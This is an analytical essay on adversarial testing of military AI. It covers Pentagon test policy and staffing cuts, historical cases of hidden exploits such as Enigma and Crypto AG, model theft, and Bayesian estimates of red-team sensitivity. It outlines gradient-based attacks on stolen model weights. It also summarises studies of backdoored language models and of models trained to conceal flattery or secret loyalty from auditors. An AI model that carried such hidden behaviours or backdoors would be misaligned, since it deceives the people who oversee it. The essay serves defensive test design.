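DoD Manual 5000.101, which contains the Pentagon's main rules for operational tests of AI, came into force in December 2024. It treats attacks on AI as part of *live-fire testing*, which traditionally meant shooting at a tank or aircraft to see what it could survive. For AI-enabled weapons, these tests must now include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Interrogation here means questioning a system to get information out of it.

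This is an important change, since a weapon that scores well on ordinary pictures may never have faced a deliberate attack on its model. But the requirement is a single line that doesn't specify how many attacks the testers should try, how long they should search or how skilled they should be, so two programmes could follow it and run tests of very different strength. The glossary defines extraction as retrieving information or features from data. It is also unclear whether this includes training a copy of the model on its outputs, the usual meaning of the word in research on attacks.

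The manual also gives testers advantages they have often lacked. Contracts should let them obtain a model's design, trained parameters and training data, so they can start with as much knowledge as an enemy who has stolen all of it. The Department of Defense requires a separate set of test data that developers never see, including examples unlike those used in training. Programme managers must decide in advance which changes to a weapon in service will trigger new tests. The Pentagon's two 2025 guidebooks give advice on the earlier, developmental stage of testing.

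When it took effect, the manual excluded generative AI and *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, as KataGo did. The Department of Defense promised to add both once test procedures had matured. In March 2026, DOT&E announced that it would re-examine and overhaul test policy, guidance and manuals as part of an effort to get weapons to troops faster.

One Pentagon project, described in DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report, tested instructions for headquarters staff who use language models to summarise documents. The aim was to save time without losing accuracy or adding risk. The description doesn't mention documents that an enemy has written to mislead the model, although the hijacking experiments suggest that this would be an obvious way to attack it.

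Methods for attacking military AI are also still under development. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E was working with laboratories, universities and red teams on tools to assess military AI. In October 2024, testers took part in an event at a Navy centre in Crane, Indiana, that set hostile AI tools against defensive ones. Three working groups followed, on test methods and tools for specialised red teams. The Pentagon began to require attacks on AI in live-fire tests while its testers were still working out how to conduct them. DARPA's SABER programme, which attacks military AI in the field, should help to develop these methods.

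### Fewer testers and fewer weapons on the list

The Pentagon's weapons testers were short of people even before it cut their numbers. In January 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that they lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against emerging technologies such as AI and electronic warfare.

Four months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. According to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025), Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year and said an internal review had found redundant work that slowed weapons delivery. Defense News' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025) cites sources who said another motive was the office's plan to oversee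 testing of Golden Dome, a $175 billion missile-defence project.

The cuts also reached the Institute for Defense Analyses, a government-funded research centre that did much of the office's technical analysis. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reports that the institute received notice ending all its tasks for the office. The institute's contractors also managed the office's store of digital test data.

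GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) traced what happened to the office's civilian posts. Some came back within months:

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Space and strategic weapons | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land weapons | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval weapons | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air weapons | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
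| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber programme has almost returned to its old size on paper, but the land section, which would oversee a small attack drone, has only about a quarter of its former posts. The office also oversees 35 per cent fewer weapons programmes, down from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025.

That drop overstates the change somewhat. DOT&E says it merged some entries and kept others under oversight for live-fire tests only. The armed services have their own test organisations, so they can still test a weapon that leaves the list. But the weapon loses an outside reviewer who can reject a weak test plan, and some of the programmes that lost this review were large. In its *Follow up letter to the Department of Defense on weapons testing*, Senator Warren's office complains that DOT&E no longer oversees operational tests of the Army's planned long-range assault aircraft,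 which will replace some of its Black Hawk helicopters.

In its 2026 review, GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise for some programmes. DOT&E says it plans to study how the cuts have affected the test workforce, and it wants cyber testers who know more about AI. In Anderson's model of two searchers, having fewer testers means that Brian, the defender, spends fewer hours looking for flaws, and nothing suggests that Paddy, the attacker, is searching less.

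### Tests with allies

Allied forces often test their equipment against American versions of the threat. The United States has test agreements with 12 countries and two groups of countries. DOT&E describes one under which an American Learjet carries devices that imitate anti-ship missiles, so that Canada's navy can check its defences at sea. Under another, Britain, Australia, Canada and the United States work on common tests of airborne electronic warfare. They have tested simulated friendly aircraft against a model of an advanced enemy air-defence network.

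Germany and Italy each have a working group with the United States that exchanges methods for testing autonomous vehicles. Allies also host tests of American-linked systems. In July 2025, the US Space Force looked for cyber weaknesses in the early-warning radar at RAF Fylingdales in England. The testers considered what an attacker could do from inside the system and from close by.

If one country has captured a jammer that its allies have only heard from a distance, sharing what it learned lets all of them test against a better copy. Different red teams may also try different attacks. But allies that share models also share any mistakes in them, so four countries passing the same simulated test is much less than four times as much evidence as one country passing it.

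### What a passed test establishes

Passing a good threat-representative test shows that a weapon can defeat particular attacks under particular conditions, and this result can hold true in war. Before the recent fighting, tests had shown that American missile defences could stop small numbers of ballistic missiles. In fiscal 2024 and 2025, Navy destroyers engaged Iranian ballistic missiles aimed at Israel, and the Army's THAAD interceptors helped defend Israel in 2025. DOT&E credits these defences with capability against real threats, though it wants more tests against large salvos. Defences will often work when an enemy relies on weapons its opponent knows well.

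A clean cyber test can also show that a system is free of basic errors. Testers know what a default password or an unencrypted radio link looks like and can check for every instance, so their test sensitivity for such faults should be high if the rules let them look at the whole system. Fixing these faults shuts out attackers with modest skills and forces a hostile state to spend more to get in. The two testers who took over a weapon in a day would have had a much harder time if its owner had already run such a check and fixed what it found.

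Exercises can measure whether a crew notices that something is wrong and recovers, which is more useful against an undisclosed exploit. In fiscal 2025, Navy ships reported more cyber incidents when red teams attacked them. DOT&E counts this as an improvement because the attacks were real and sailors were catching more of them. It credits a team of cyber defenders placed on board and responses prepared in advance. In a nuclear command exercise, defenders had also become better at combining warnings from different networks. Elsewhere, assessors still found gaps in how ships report incidents and in how the services pass on intelligence about attacks.

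A crew doesn't need to know how an exploit works to respond to its effects. If attack drones stop detecting tanks that scouts can see, the crew can switch to manual control and send the footage to the engineers. Testers can rehearse this without discovering any exploits. They could secretly alter a drone's software so that it fails to detect certain tanks, then time how long the crew takes to stop trusting it. If most crews took two days, the drone's owner would have an estimate of how long such an attack might go unnoticed, at least when scouts are nearby to check what the drone reports.

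## Case histories: stolen designs and countermeasures kept secret

A crew can work around an exploit only if it notices that something is wrong. Governments were secretly exploiting each other's equipment long before AI, and some of these operations are now public. They show roughly how long an exploit can stay hidden while its victim keeps checking the equipment.

### Enigma: a cipher that passed its reviews

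In the Second World War, the German armed forces encrypted much of their radio traffic with a machine called Enigma. It passed each letter through rotating wheels and, in the military version, a plugboard. Its maker advertised more than 15 trillion possible substitutions for each letter.

Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* describes how Polish codebreakers worked out the wiring of the German Enigma machine in the 1930s from intercepted signals and a few documents from a spy. They passed their methods to Britain and France as a German attack approached. From early 1940, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read messages in the German air force's main key almost continuously. In March 1944, they worked on more than 100,000 non-naval messages and solved the keys for over half.

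The Germans had strong evidence of a problem with Enigma from the start. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a once-secret history that the US National Security Agency released in 2007, traces their response. In late 1939, after conquering Poland, they found decrypted German messages among captured papers. Polish prisoners said their side had broken Enigma, but those who talked didn't know how Polish mathematicians had done it.

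German specialists then studied the machine again and found a weakness. Operators enciphered the setting for each message twice, so a codebreaker knew that two parts of the signal hid the same letters. The specialists thought exploiting this would take a special machine or a lengthy punch-card operation, and they doubted that the Poles had managed it. They changed the procedure, raised the number of plugboard connections from six to ten, and stopped worrying.

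The Germans were right that an attack required machinery, but the Poles had built some and the British soon built more. An Allied prisoner in North Africa later mentioned a very large joint "park" of punch-card equipment, apparently a garbled reference to Bletchley Park, but nobody followed this up. In Anderson's search model, the Germans knew roughly what the flaw was but badly underestimated the enemy's effort.

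The German navy had its own warnings. Over several days in early August 1943, Allied forces turned up at every one of its meetings at sea. That month, an agent in the US Navy Department reported that the Americans were reading current orders to U-boats. The navy preferred to blame radar and treason. It apparently didn't know about the evidence from Poland, and a secrecy directive from Hitler kept the agent's report from the cipher experts at armed forces headquarters. Ratcliff's *Search for Security* concludes that several of the navy's investigations used flawed methods and dismissed rather obvious signs.

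Meyer thinks the Germans suspected more than this suggests. From 1943 they behaved as if they knew about a large Allied codebreaking effort and moved important messages to cables and couriers. But they thought the Allies depended on stolen or betrayed keys, so they mostly guarded against theft. An improved wheel that could have stopped the codebreakers was ready for production in February 1943, but the Germans put off the decision on it because they still considered Enigma secure.

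In July 1944, the German navy told a lieutenant named Hans-Joachim Frowein to investigate Enigma's security. He had no experience with the machine and started with a staff of 12, which his superiors later cut. *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII* (Weierud and Zabell, 2019) reports that within six months he had found an attack that needed only a correct guess at 25 letters of the original message. Meyer gives the figure as 50. The navy ordered changes to the rotors, but the order came too late to matter.

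Frowein's success is encouraging for testers, because a small team that tried to break the machine found a flaw that years of reassuring reviews had missed. The flaw could be found, but the earlier reviews had low test sensitivity. Weierud and Zabell also blame the way Germany organised the work. The country had six major codebreaking organisations that barely cooperated, and the army refused to give codebreakers its own traffic to check.

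The breaking of Enigma is a clear case of an exploit in use. The Allies used decrypted orders to steer ships around U-boats, and they sank the *Schorndorf* after reading instructions to two submarines assigned to support her. Historians can only infer how much codebreaking changed the war as a whole, because they cannot observe how the war would have gone without it.

The Allies' success in reading Enigma stayed secret until 1974, when a book published with official British approval revealed it. In 1970, Heinz Bonatz, a former head of German naval codebreaking, still insisted that the Allies could not have read Enigma regularly. One of his reasons was that they would never have kept quiet about such a triumph.

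### Crypto AG: a flaw that customers paid for

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it in 1970 and rigged its machines so that the agencies could easily read customers' messages. According to the trade site SecurityWeek, the company supplied about 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, between the Second World War and the start of this century.

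It isn't clear how carefully these customers tested what they bought. An ordinary acceptance test would confirm that the machine encrypts a message and that the right key decrypts it, and a rigged machine can pass every time. To find the rigging, a customer would have had to analyse the cipher about as well as the specialists who weakened it. For some machine-learning systems, a supplier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect.

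At least one outsider, the Swiss intelligence service, knew from 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company, according to a parliamentary inquiry reported in TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm* (2020). The service benefited from an "information collaboration" and didn't tell its own government. A count of published rediscoveries, such as RAND's study of zero-days, would not include this discovery. A third country's intelligence service that finds an exploit may prefer to share in the resulting intelligence rather than warn the victim.

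The Swiss government learned of the affair in November 2019. Le News' *The Swiss company that spied on the world* (2020) recounts that the affair became public the following February, after *The Washington Post* and other media investigated. The two agencies had bought the company 50 years earlier.

This exploit was also in use. According to an internal CIA history cited by SecurityWeek, the machines accounted for roughly 40 per cent of the foreign communications that American codebreakers processed in the 1980s. The agency was describing its own success, and the figure measures how much the codebreakers read, not what difference the messages made to any war or negotiation.

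### Tolkachev: radar designs and test results

Adolf Tolkachev worked at a Moscow institute that developed radars for Soviet fighters. He approached an American at a petrol station in January 1977, but the CIA suspected a KGB trap and kept him waiting for more than a year. By January 1985, he had handed over hundreds of rolls of film and hundreds of pages of notes, according to *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003), which drew on the agency's files.

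His material included complete documentation for weapons not yet in service and data from tests of how well Soviet fighter radars resisted jamming. The Soviets had therefore tested their radars against the right kind of threat. But anyone with the test data could see what the testers had tried and how the radars had performed, and could look for something the testers had left out. An army that keeps detailed records of attacks on its own AI systems runs the same risk.

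In December 1979, the institute also began making staff leave their building passes at the library when they borrowed secret documents, so Tolkachev could no longer take papers home to photograph. It dropped the rule two months later because employees wanted to go shopping at lunchtime. In April 1983, security officers investigated a suspected leak about a fighter's target-recognition system and asked for a list of everyone with access. Tolkachev burned what he could of his spying equipment and kept a poison pill with him, but nobody arrested him, and he went back to work for the CIA.

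The KGB caught him in 1985. The leading suspect in his betrayal is Edward Lee Howard, whom the CIA had briefed on the operation and then dismissed. A 1980 CIA memorandum had estimated that the stolen designs would remain useful for at least eight to ten years after the Soviets discovered the theft, because replacing the compromised technology would take that long.

In *Verifying Tolkachev*, Keeler recalls how the US Air Force checked some of the material. One of its officers, a physicist, had an electronic warfare laboratory at his home near Washington. When necessary, he built hardware there from the stolen blueprints, with the house under armed guard. This is the closest the four cases come to an adversary testing a stolen system in private.

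Royden reports, for example, that the intelligence led the Air Force to completely change its plans for an electronics package on one of its newest fighters. Murphy (2015), in *America's Soviet Sweetheart*, adds that the intelligence affected pilot training and that the Air Force estimated its research and development savings at $2 billion.

The effect of Tolkachev's intelligence on combat is harder to establish. US Air Force fighters beat Soviet-built ones 48 to zero over Iraq and the Balkans in the 1990s. Dujmovic (2016), in a review of *The Billion Dollar Spy*, is persuaded that the intelligence was one of many reasons. That is plausible, but the score alone isn't enough to isolate Tolkachev's contribution. Another former CIA historian has argued that Tolkachev was a KGB deception, which Dujmovic dismisses as speculation.

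### Su Bin: files from a contractor's servers

Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aviation trade, helped to steal American aircraft data without a spy inside the company. In the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin*, he admitted that from October 2008 he worked with two people in China to break into the networks of defence companies. One of the two sent Su lists of the files he could reach, Su marked the useful ones in yellow, and his partner stole them. Su translated some of the stolen files into Chinese, and the group wrote reports explaining their value.

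Their targets included Boeing's servers for the C-17 transport aircraft, some of which held files detailed enough to make the plane's parts. Adam Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that they stole about 630,000 files. Su also edited a flight-test plan for a US military aircraft, written partly in English and partly in Chinese.

The C-17 had been in service for years and had passed its flight tests, but such tests cannot reveal that someone is copying files from the manufacturer. The conspiracy ended in May 2014 according to the plea agreement, but in March according to the US Department of Justice's announcement. Canadian authorities arrested Su in July 2014, and a judge in Los Angeles sentenced him to 46 months in prison in 2016.

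Su admitted that he wanted to sell the data. SecurityWeek reported that the court documents did not identify the recipient. The documents establish the theft of information that could help someone copy an aircraft or look for its weaknesses, but any effect on a military operation would be a guess.

The four cases differ in what the adversary actually had:

| Case | What the adversary had | Period before it came out | How it came out |
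|---|---|---|---|
| Enigma | An exploit in use | 1930s to 1974 | An officially approved book |
| Crypto AG | An exploit in use | 1970 to 2020 | Press investigation |
| Tolkachev | Knowledge that could help build one | 1977 to 1985 | Probably a former CIA officer |
| Su Bin | Knowledge that could help build one | 2008 to 2014 | A criminal case |

No owner uncovered any of these secrets by testing the equipment. Frowein's tests came closest, but they showed only that an enemy could break Enigma, not that one already had.

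### What a stolen AI model would add

The American officer had to build hardware before he could test Tolkachev's designs. A learned system's trained parameters, called weights, fit in a computer file. Anyone who copies that file and the software that runs it has an exact copy of the attack drone's recognition program. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft.

The thief can then test the copy as often as they like. A computer that could run the program on 1,000 pictures a second would try about 32 billion in a year, so even a random search would hit a one-in-a-billion flaw about 30 times. The parameters also allow a much faster search. For each pixel, a program can calculate whether making it slightly lighter or darker would make the answer "tank" less likely. It changes all the pixels accordingly and repeats the calculation until the answer changes.

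Stealing a model ends the owner's advantage of being the only one who can search the real model for exploits. The size of that advantage varied widely in the laboratory experiments. Theft doesn't make the enemy a better searcher than the owner, who can run the same searches on the original. A pattern that works on the copy may still fail outdoors or after an update.

Stolen designs, hidden flaws and overconfident reviews are all older than AI, but learned systems make private testing easier and flaws harder to repair. If someone had shown German engineers how to break Enigma, the engineers could have traced the weakness to a wheel or a procedure and changed it, but a vision model usually has no single part or procedure that can be changed to fix a flaw.

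Replacing a learned model may take only weeks, though, whereas the CIA expected the Soviets to need eight to ten years after Tolkachev. That speed helps only if the owner knows about the theft, and retraining may leave the weakness in place.

Much of what became public about model theft in 2025 and 2026 concerns *distillation*, a form of model extraction that trains a substitute on a model's answers. US agencies reported in September 2026 that six Chinese companies had distilled leading American models since at least late 2024, according to OffSeq's *US says Chinese firms extracted billions of tokens from frontier AI models* (2026). (A token is a word or part of one.) Just Security, a legal and policy journal, describes disclosures from February 2026 that documented distillation on an industrial scale. Google reported a rise in model extraction attempts that same month, according to ThreatCluster's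 *Rise in AI Model Theft and Misuse by Threat Actors* (2026).

Distillation produces an inexact copy and requires access to the model's answers. It is therefore a concern for armed forces that use commercial language models, but much less of a concern for a drone that no outsider can query. To get that drone's parameters, an enemy would have to capture the drone or break into a computer that stores them, much as Su's partner broke into Boeing's computers.

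In a 2024 study of how to protect the parameters of advanced AI models, RAND called for substantial new investment in security. The distillation reports don't show whether a state has already stolen a military model's parameters or design. A successful thief would have strong reasons to hide the theft, and an owner who discovered it might too.

### When states reveal a secret capability

A secret weapon can't deter anyone. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks the country, but has not yet announced it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) draws on the film to introduce the problem of using capabilities that depend on secrecy to deter an enemy.

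A later article, *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020), examined how states handle this trade-off during long peacetime rivalries. Revealing a capability can bring political gains by showing the rival that it is weaker than it thought, but it also gives the rival a chance to develop a countermeasure. According to the article, most earlier research emphasised that states have few incentives to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long found that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it can potentially be duplicated and when the rival may be unable to counter it.

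By this reasoning, the Allies had good reason to hide their success against Enigma. When the German navy gave its U-boats a version with a fourth rotor in February 1942, Bletchley Park couldn't read their messages again until December. A deliberate effort to shut the codebreakers out might have kept them out for longer.

A pattern of tape that hides a tank from an attack drone is worth keeping secret if the drone's owner could retrain the model against it. But an enemy with a stolen copy of the model might be able to produce a new pattern every day, and the owner might have no general fix. Such an enemy could drive a disguised tank past a drone in peacetime without losing much, and leave the owner to worry about what else it had. Weaknesses that are hard to repair may therefore be the ones states are most willing to reveal.

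If states behave this way, they will tend to reveal exploits that they can replace or that the targeted system's owner can't fix, and hold back those that a single update would ruin. A demonstration would then be a reason to suspect that the enemy has more exploits, but the absence of one would reveal little. Green and Long's argument includes no estimate of how many exploits stay hidden.

A state may also wait for a crisis to reveal a secret capability. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, identifies three uses for revealing it then: to substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. By then the weapon's owner may have only days or weeks to respond. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, debate another consideration in deciding whether to reveal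 a capability, the risk that the technology will spread.

### The cases missing from the record

Historians know about these four cases because somebody published a book, leaked a document, betrayed a spy or brought a prosecution. The record omits exploits that still work, which makes secret exploits look rarer than they are. It also omits most of those that failed, such as a jamming technique that an enemy's routine upgrade happened to defeat, or stolen files that nobody could understand. That makes exploits look more reliable than they are. The published histories could look much the same whether four operations had succeeded out of five or out of 500.

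The historical record of codebreaking is especially incomplete. Weierud and Zabell point out that states are usually reluctant to advertise their successes, that many German documents did not survive the war, and that few of the German mathematicians involved wanted to discuss their work afterwards.

The histories do record some failures to break ciphers. At Dunkirk, the Germans captured several of Britain's Typex cipher machines without their rotors, and according to Meyer they had no success against Typex. The Allies did not begin exploiting a German Foreign Office cipher introduced in 1923 until early 1945. These cases show that an enemy may never find an exploit even with captured equipment, and that a flawed system can stay secure for two decades.

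Some famous successes probably never happened. Dujmovic, who spent ten years reviewing intelligence books as a CIA historian, calls it a persistent myth that the CIA doctored technology bound for the Soviet Union and caused a huge gas pipeline explosion in 1982. He writes that American officials discussed such sabotage until 1986 but never approved it.

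## How much confidence a test result should carry

When a red team attacks the drone for a month and can't defeat it, the army has some evidence that an enemy can't either. How confident the army should be depends on how likely an enemy exploit seemed before the test and how good the red team is at finding exploits. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, combines the two.

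### The odds after a clean test

Suppose the army starts by putting the chance that the enemy holds a usable exploit at 50 per cent, and its red team has a test sensitivity of 30 per cent. Imagine 1,000 armies in this position. In 500 cases the enemy has an exploit, and the red team misses it in 350 of them. In the other 500 there is nothing to find, so the test comes back clean. Of the 850 armies with a clean result, 350 face an exploit anyway:

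350 ÷ (350 + 500) = 41 per cent

A red team with a sensitivity of 90 per cent would miss only 50 of the 500 exploits:

50 ÷ (50 + 500) = 9 per cent

Now suppose the army learns that spies have copied the drone's design, and raises its starting estimate to 80 per cent. Of the 1,000 armies, 800 face an exploit, and the weaker red team misses 560 of them:

560 ÷ (560 + 200) = 74 per cent

A clean test multiplies the odds that an exploit exists by one minus the test's sensitivity. A clean result from a test with 30 per cent sensitivity lowers odds of 4 to 1 to 2.8 to 1, which is why the espionage case barely improves.

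| Chance of an exploit before the test | After a clean test, 30% sensitivity | 60% sensitivity | 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 9% |
| 80% | 74% | 62% | 29% |

The starting estimate is a judgement on which reasonable people will disagree. The laboratory experiments are a reason to raise it, because attackers usually beat a learned system they could practise on, but the field trials support a lower figure, since many exploits stop working outdoors. An army can do the calculation with both a low and a high estimate and see whether its decision changes.

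Repeating the test may help less than the formula implies. If each test had a fresh 30 per cent chance of finding the exploit, ten clean tests would cut the probability that one exists from 50 per cent to below 3. But the 30 per cent might mean that the red team's methods always find three exploits in ten and never the other seven. Ten clean tests would then leave the probability at 41 per cent, the same as after one.

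A single figure for sensitivity also does not distinguish between familiar and unforeseen attacks. Suppose the army splits its 50 per cent estimate that the enemy has an exploit into 25 per cent for a familiar kind and 25 per cent for a kind its testers have never imagined. The red team finds 90 per cent of the familiar kind and none of the other. After a clean test, the chance that the enemy has an exploit is 35 per cent. A perfect test for familiar kinds would lower it only to 33 per cent, so another year of the same testing would barely reduce the estimate.

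That "none" and the 25 per cent are both guesses, and nobody can replace the "none" with a measured figure because testers can't plant examples of an attack they have never imagined.

### Measuring what a red team misses

For familiar kinds of attack, an army can plant flaws and see how many its testers find. The largest public exercise of this sort was TrojAI, run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how government evaluators trained many models, hid backdoors in some, and ran competing teams' detectors on models the teams had never seen.

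The evaluators scored each detector by how often it rated a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In one round with language models, where the triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time, four teams scored 1. The evaluators then tried those detectors on models with less reliable triggers, and the worst result was close to guessing. That comparison used only 12 models, and in an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors typically lowered the score by less than 0.05. Still, an owner who tested a detector only on strong backdoors would have estimated its sensitivity at near 100 per cent, and an enemy who settled for a trigger that works most of the time might have evaded it.

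How easily a test finds a flaw can depend as much on how the flaw was planted as on what it is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have one of 14 unwanted behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses. It identified the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time using ordinary chat, and 58 per cent with the best additional tool. With that tool, it succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also had tougher training in concealment. These behaviours were not military exploits, but an enemy also chooses how to plant a backdoor, and the flaws an owner plants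 for practice may be easier to find than the enemy's.

The share of planted flaws that a test finds can depend on how many were planted. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), one language model found 91 per cent of the flaws in C programs when each file contained one, but 39 per cent when each contained nine, because models tended to stop after finding a few. A small number of planted flaws also makes the estimate of sensitivity less certain. If a red team finds 14 of 20 planted exploits, the best estimate of its sensitivity is 70 per cent, but the 95 per cent range runs from about 46 to 88. If the estimated probability that an exploit exists was 50 per cent before the test, a clean result could lower it to anywhere from 11 to 35 per cent.

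Real flaws are better than planted ones for measuring how well a team finds flaws. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a method in which one team looks for flaws, nobody fixes them, and a second team searches the same software. Suppose the second team finds 15 ways to fool the drone, and the first team had already found 12 of them. The first team's sensitivity to flaws of the sort the second team finds is then about 80 per cent. The army can do this on a copy of the software, so troops don't have to use a version with known flaws in the meantime.

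The calculation assumes that the two teams search independently, which they rarely do. If both trained at the same school and tried only printed patterns, their lists could match perfectly while both missed that any loud noise would bring the drone down. According to *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), an estimate of the hidden total always depends on such an assumption, which can't be tested from the lists alone. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) notes that it often isn't obvious whether two crashes come from the same flaw. Two patterns of tape that hide the same edge of a turret could count as one flaw or two, and that choice changes the estimate.

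AI tools can make nominally separate teams more alike. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an audit in which Claude models checked instructions that Claude models had written. The ninth round found nothing, but the paper warns that this shows only internal consistency, because the writer and the inspector could have the same blind spots. Using different teams did help in TrojAI, where combinations of detectors from several teams beat combinations from a single team. The advantage was less consistent on another set of models that the evaluators had held back.

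An army can also give its red team everything a spy could steal, including the design, the trained parameters and the training data, so it no longer has to guess how much a theft would help the enemy. If a separate team attacks without this material, the difference between the two teams' results roughly measures the advantage it gives against this particular drone.

But access only helps testers who can use it. In *AuditBench*, tools for reading a model's internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models. They made little difference on models trained with example conversations, and overall they did worse than the best tools that only questioned the model. An enemy laboratory with the same files might have better tools or ten times as many people.

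Finally, testers can record how much work each new finding takes. Suppose a red team finds exploits after 10, 30, 80 and 200 hours, then finds no more before stopping at 600. The next exploit would probably have taken well over 400 hours of work after the fourth. An enemy team of ten with the same skills could put in 400 hours in one working week. Like an estimate of the price to break the system, this figure applies only to attackers who use the red team's methods.

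A long gap between findings can mean that few exploits remain or that the testers have run out of ideas. *Assurances in Software Testing* proposes extending the curve of findings to estimate how many flaws a testing tool would find if it ran indefinitely. That total covers only the flaws the tool can reach, and the paper recommends measuring how much the search spaces of different tools overlap. A new attacker that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo found the ring attack after the first attacker had stopped winning altogether.

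The hours spent on testing are also hard to count. The testers of an AI safeguard described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) worked whenever they liked, so the researchers estimated their hours from the periods in which the testers sent queries, and adjusted the estimate to fit what some of them reported in a survey. The researchers acknowledge that people may overestimate their own hours, which would make a system look harder to break than it is.

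### An honest test claim

A test report might include the sentence "Testing proved that the drone's target recognition is secure against enemy deception." A commander can't tell from this what the testers tried or whether the claim still applies. An honest version would include the following, with invented figures:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Recognition model 4.2, on the standard camera and computer |
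| Attack classes tried | Printed patterns, netting and decoys, by day, from 30 to 120 metres. Not tried: smoke, lasers, sound, poisoned training data or intrusion into the control station |
| Attacker access assumed | Full design, parameters and training data |
| Effort | Six people for 900 hours in total, plus 5,000 hours on graphics processors |
| Findings | 11 patterns that hid a tank on most passes. Retraining stopped nine, and two still work. In a separate exercise, the team found 14 of 20 planted patterns |
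| Expiry | After 12 months, or sooner if engineers retrain the model, a drone falls into enemy hands, or researchers publish a relevant new attack |

A commander with no time to read a table could be given this summary: "In 900 hours, six testers with access to the full design found 11 patterns that hide a tank from version 4.2 by day. Two of them still work. The testers did not test smoke, lasers, sound, poisoned data or intrusion. This result expires in 12 months or after any retraining."

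This claim is less comforting than the original, but much more useful. The commander knows to expect trouble from two particular patterns and to be careful about smoke. An intelligence officer can compare the 900 hours with the time an enemy laboratory probably puts in. If another team breaks the drone in 50 hours with netting, everyone can see which part of the claim needs revising.

The list of untried attacks needs the most care, because testers tend to leave out whatever falls outside their speciality. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that current teams concentrate on flaws in the model and neglect the people and systems around it. It recommends that red teams start work when a system is first proposed, and ask how an adversary might exploit it and whether it needs AI at all. A team that gets the drone only after it is built can't easily ask for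 a second kind of sensor.

Fixing nine patterns makes the drone safer, but finding 11 in 900 hours suggests that there are more. Reese and colleagues report that in TrojAI, some clean models had picked up accidental weaknesses that looked like backdoors, so detectors flagged them by mistake. Such a false alarm isn't evidence of sabotage, but it may reveal a weakness that an enemy can use.

### Listing what would defeat each claim

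A test claim is one part of the argument for trusting a weapon. Engineers in safety-critical industries set out the whole argument in an *assurance case*. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff of the Pentagon's AI office, defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about the system is true. Its main claim for any military AI system is that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Developers divide this into smaller claims and attach evidence to each.

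One purpose of an argument that has to cover the whole system is to make weaknesses that fall between departments easier to spot. Kapusta and colleagues describe a case in which hackers test a robot's ordinary software while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both approve the robot, and neither notices that a doctored image could make it move dangerously.

Some assurance cases also list *defeaters* under each claim, meaning facts that would undermine it. For the attack drone, part of the list might look like this:

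| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The drone recognises at least 99% of tanks in ordinary conditions | 300 clean flights | Fighting moves to terrain or weather outside the trials |
| The red team would have found most printed patterns | It found 14 of 20 planted ones | The planted patterns were easier to find than an enemy's |
| No enemy has the current model | Access records and no reported losses | A missing drone, or a break-in at a supplier |
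| The warhead cannot arm outside the approved area | Proof and tests of a small separate controller | The enemy can forge the drone's position |

Writing the list forces the drone's supporters to think like its enemies, and it gives the army events to watch for once the drone is fielded. If a drone goes missing near the front, someone can look up which claims depended on the enemy not having one. The army would then raise its starting estimate, perhaps from 50 to 80 per cent, and redo the Bayesian calculation. Kapusta and colleagues don't require such a list, but they require a new assessment at regular intervals, after major changes and when an unanticipated risk is discovered.

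An assurance case can't list a defeater that nobody has imagined, so it should always include an entry for an attack of an unknown kind, which it will have little evidence against. The last claim in the table is less exposed to such an attack than the others, because runtime assurance limits where the drone can do damage whatever the recognition model does. Kapusta and colleagues let each programme decide how much confidence is "sufficient".

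### Deciding how far to rely on the drone

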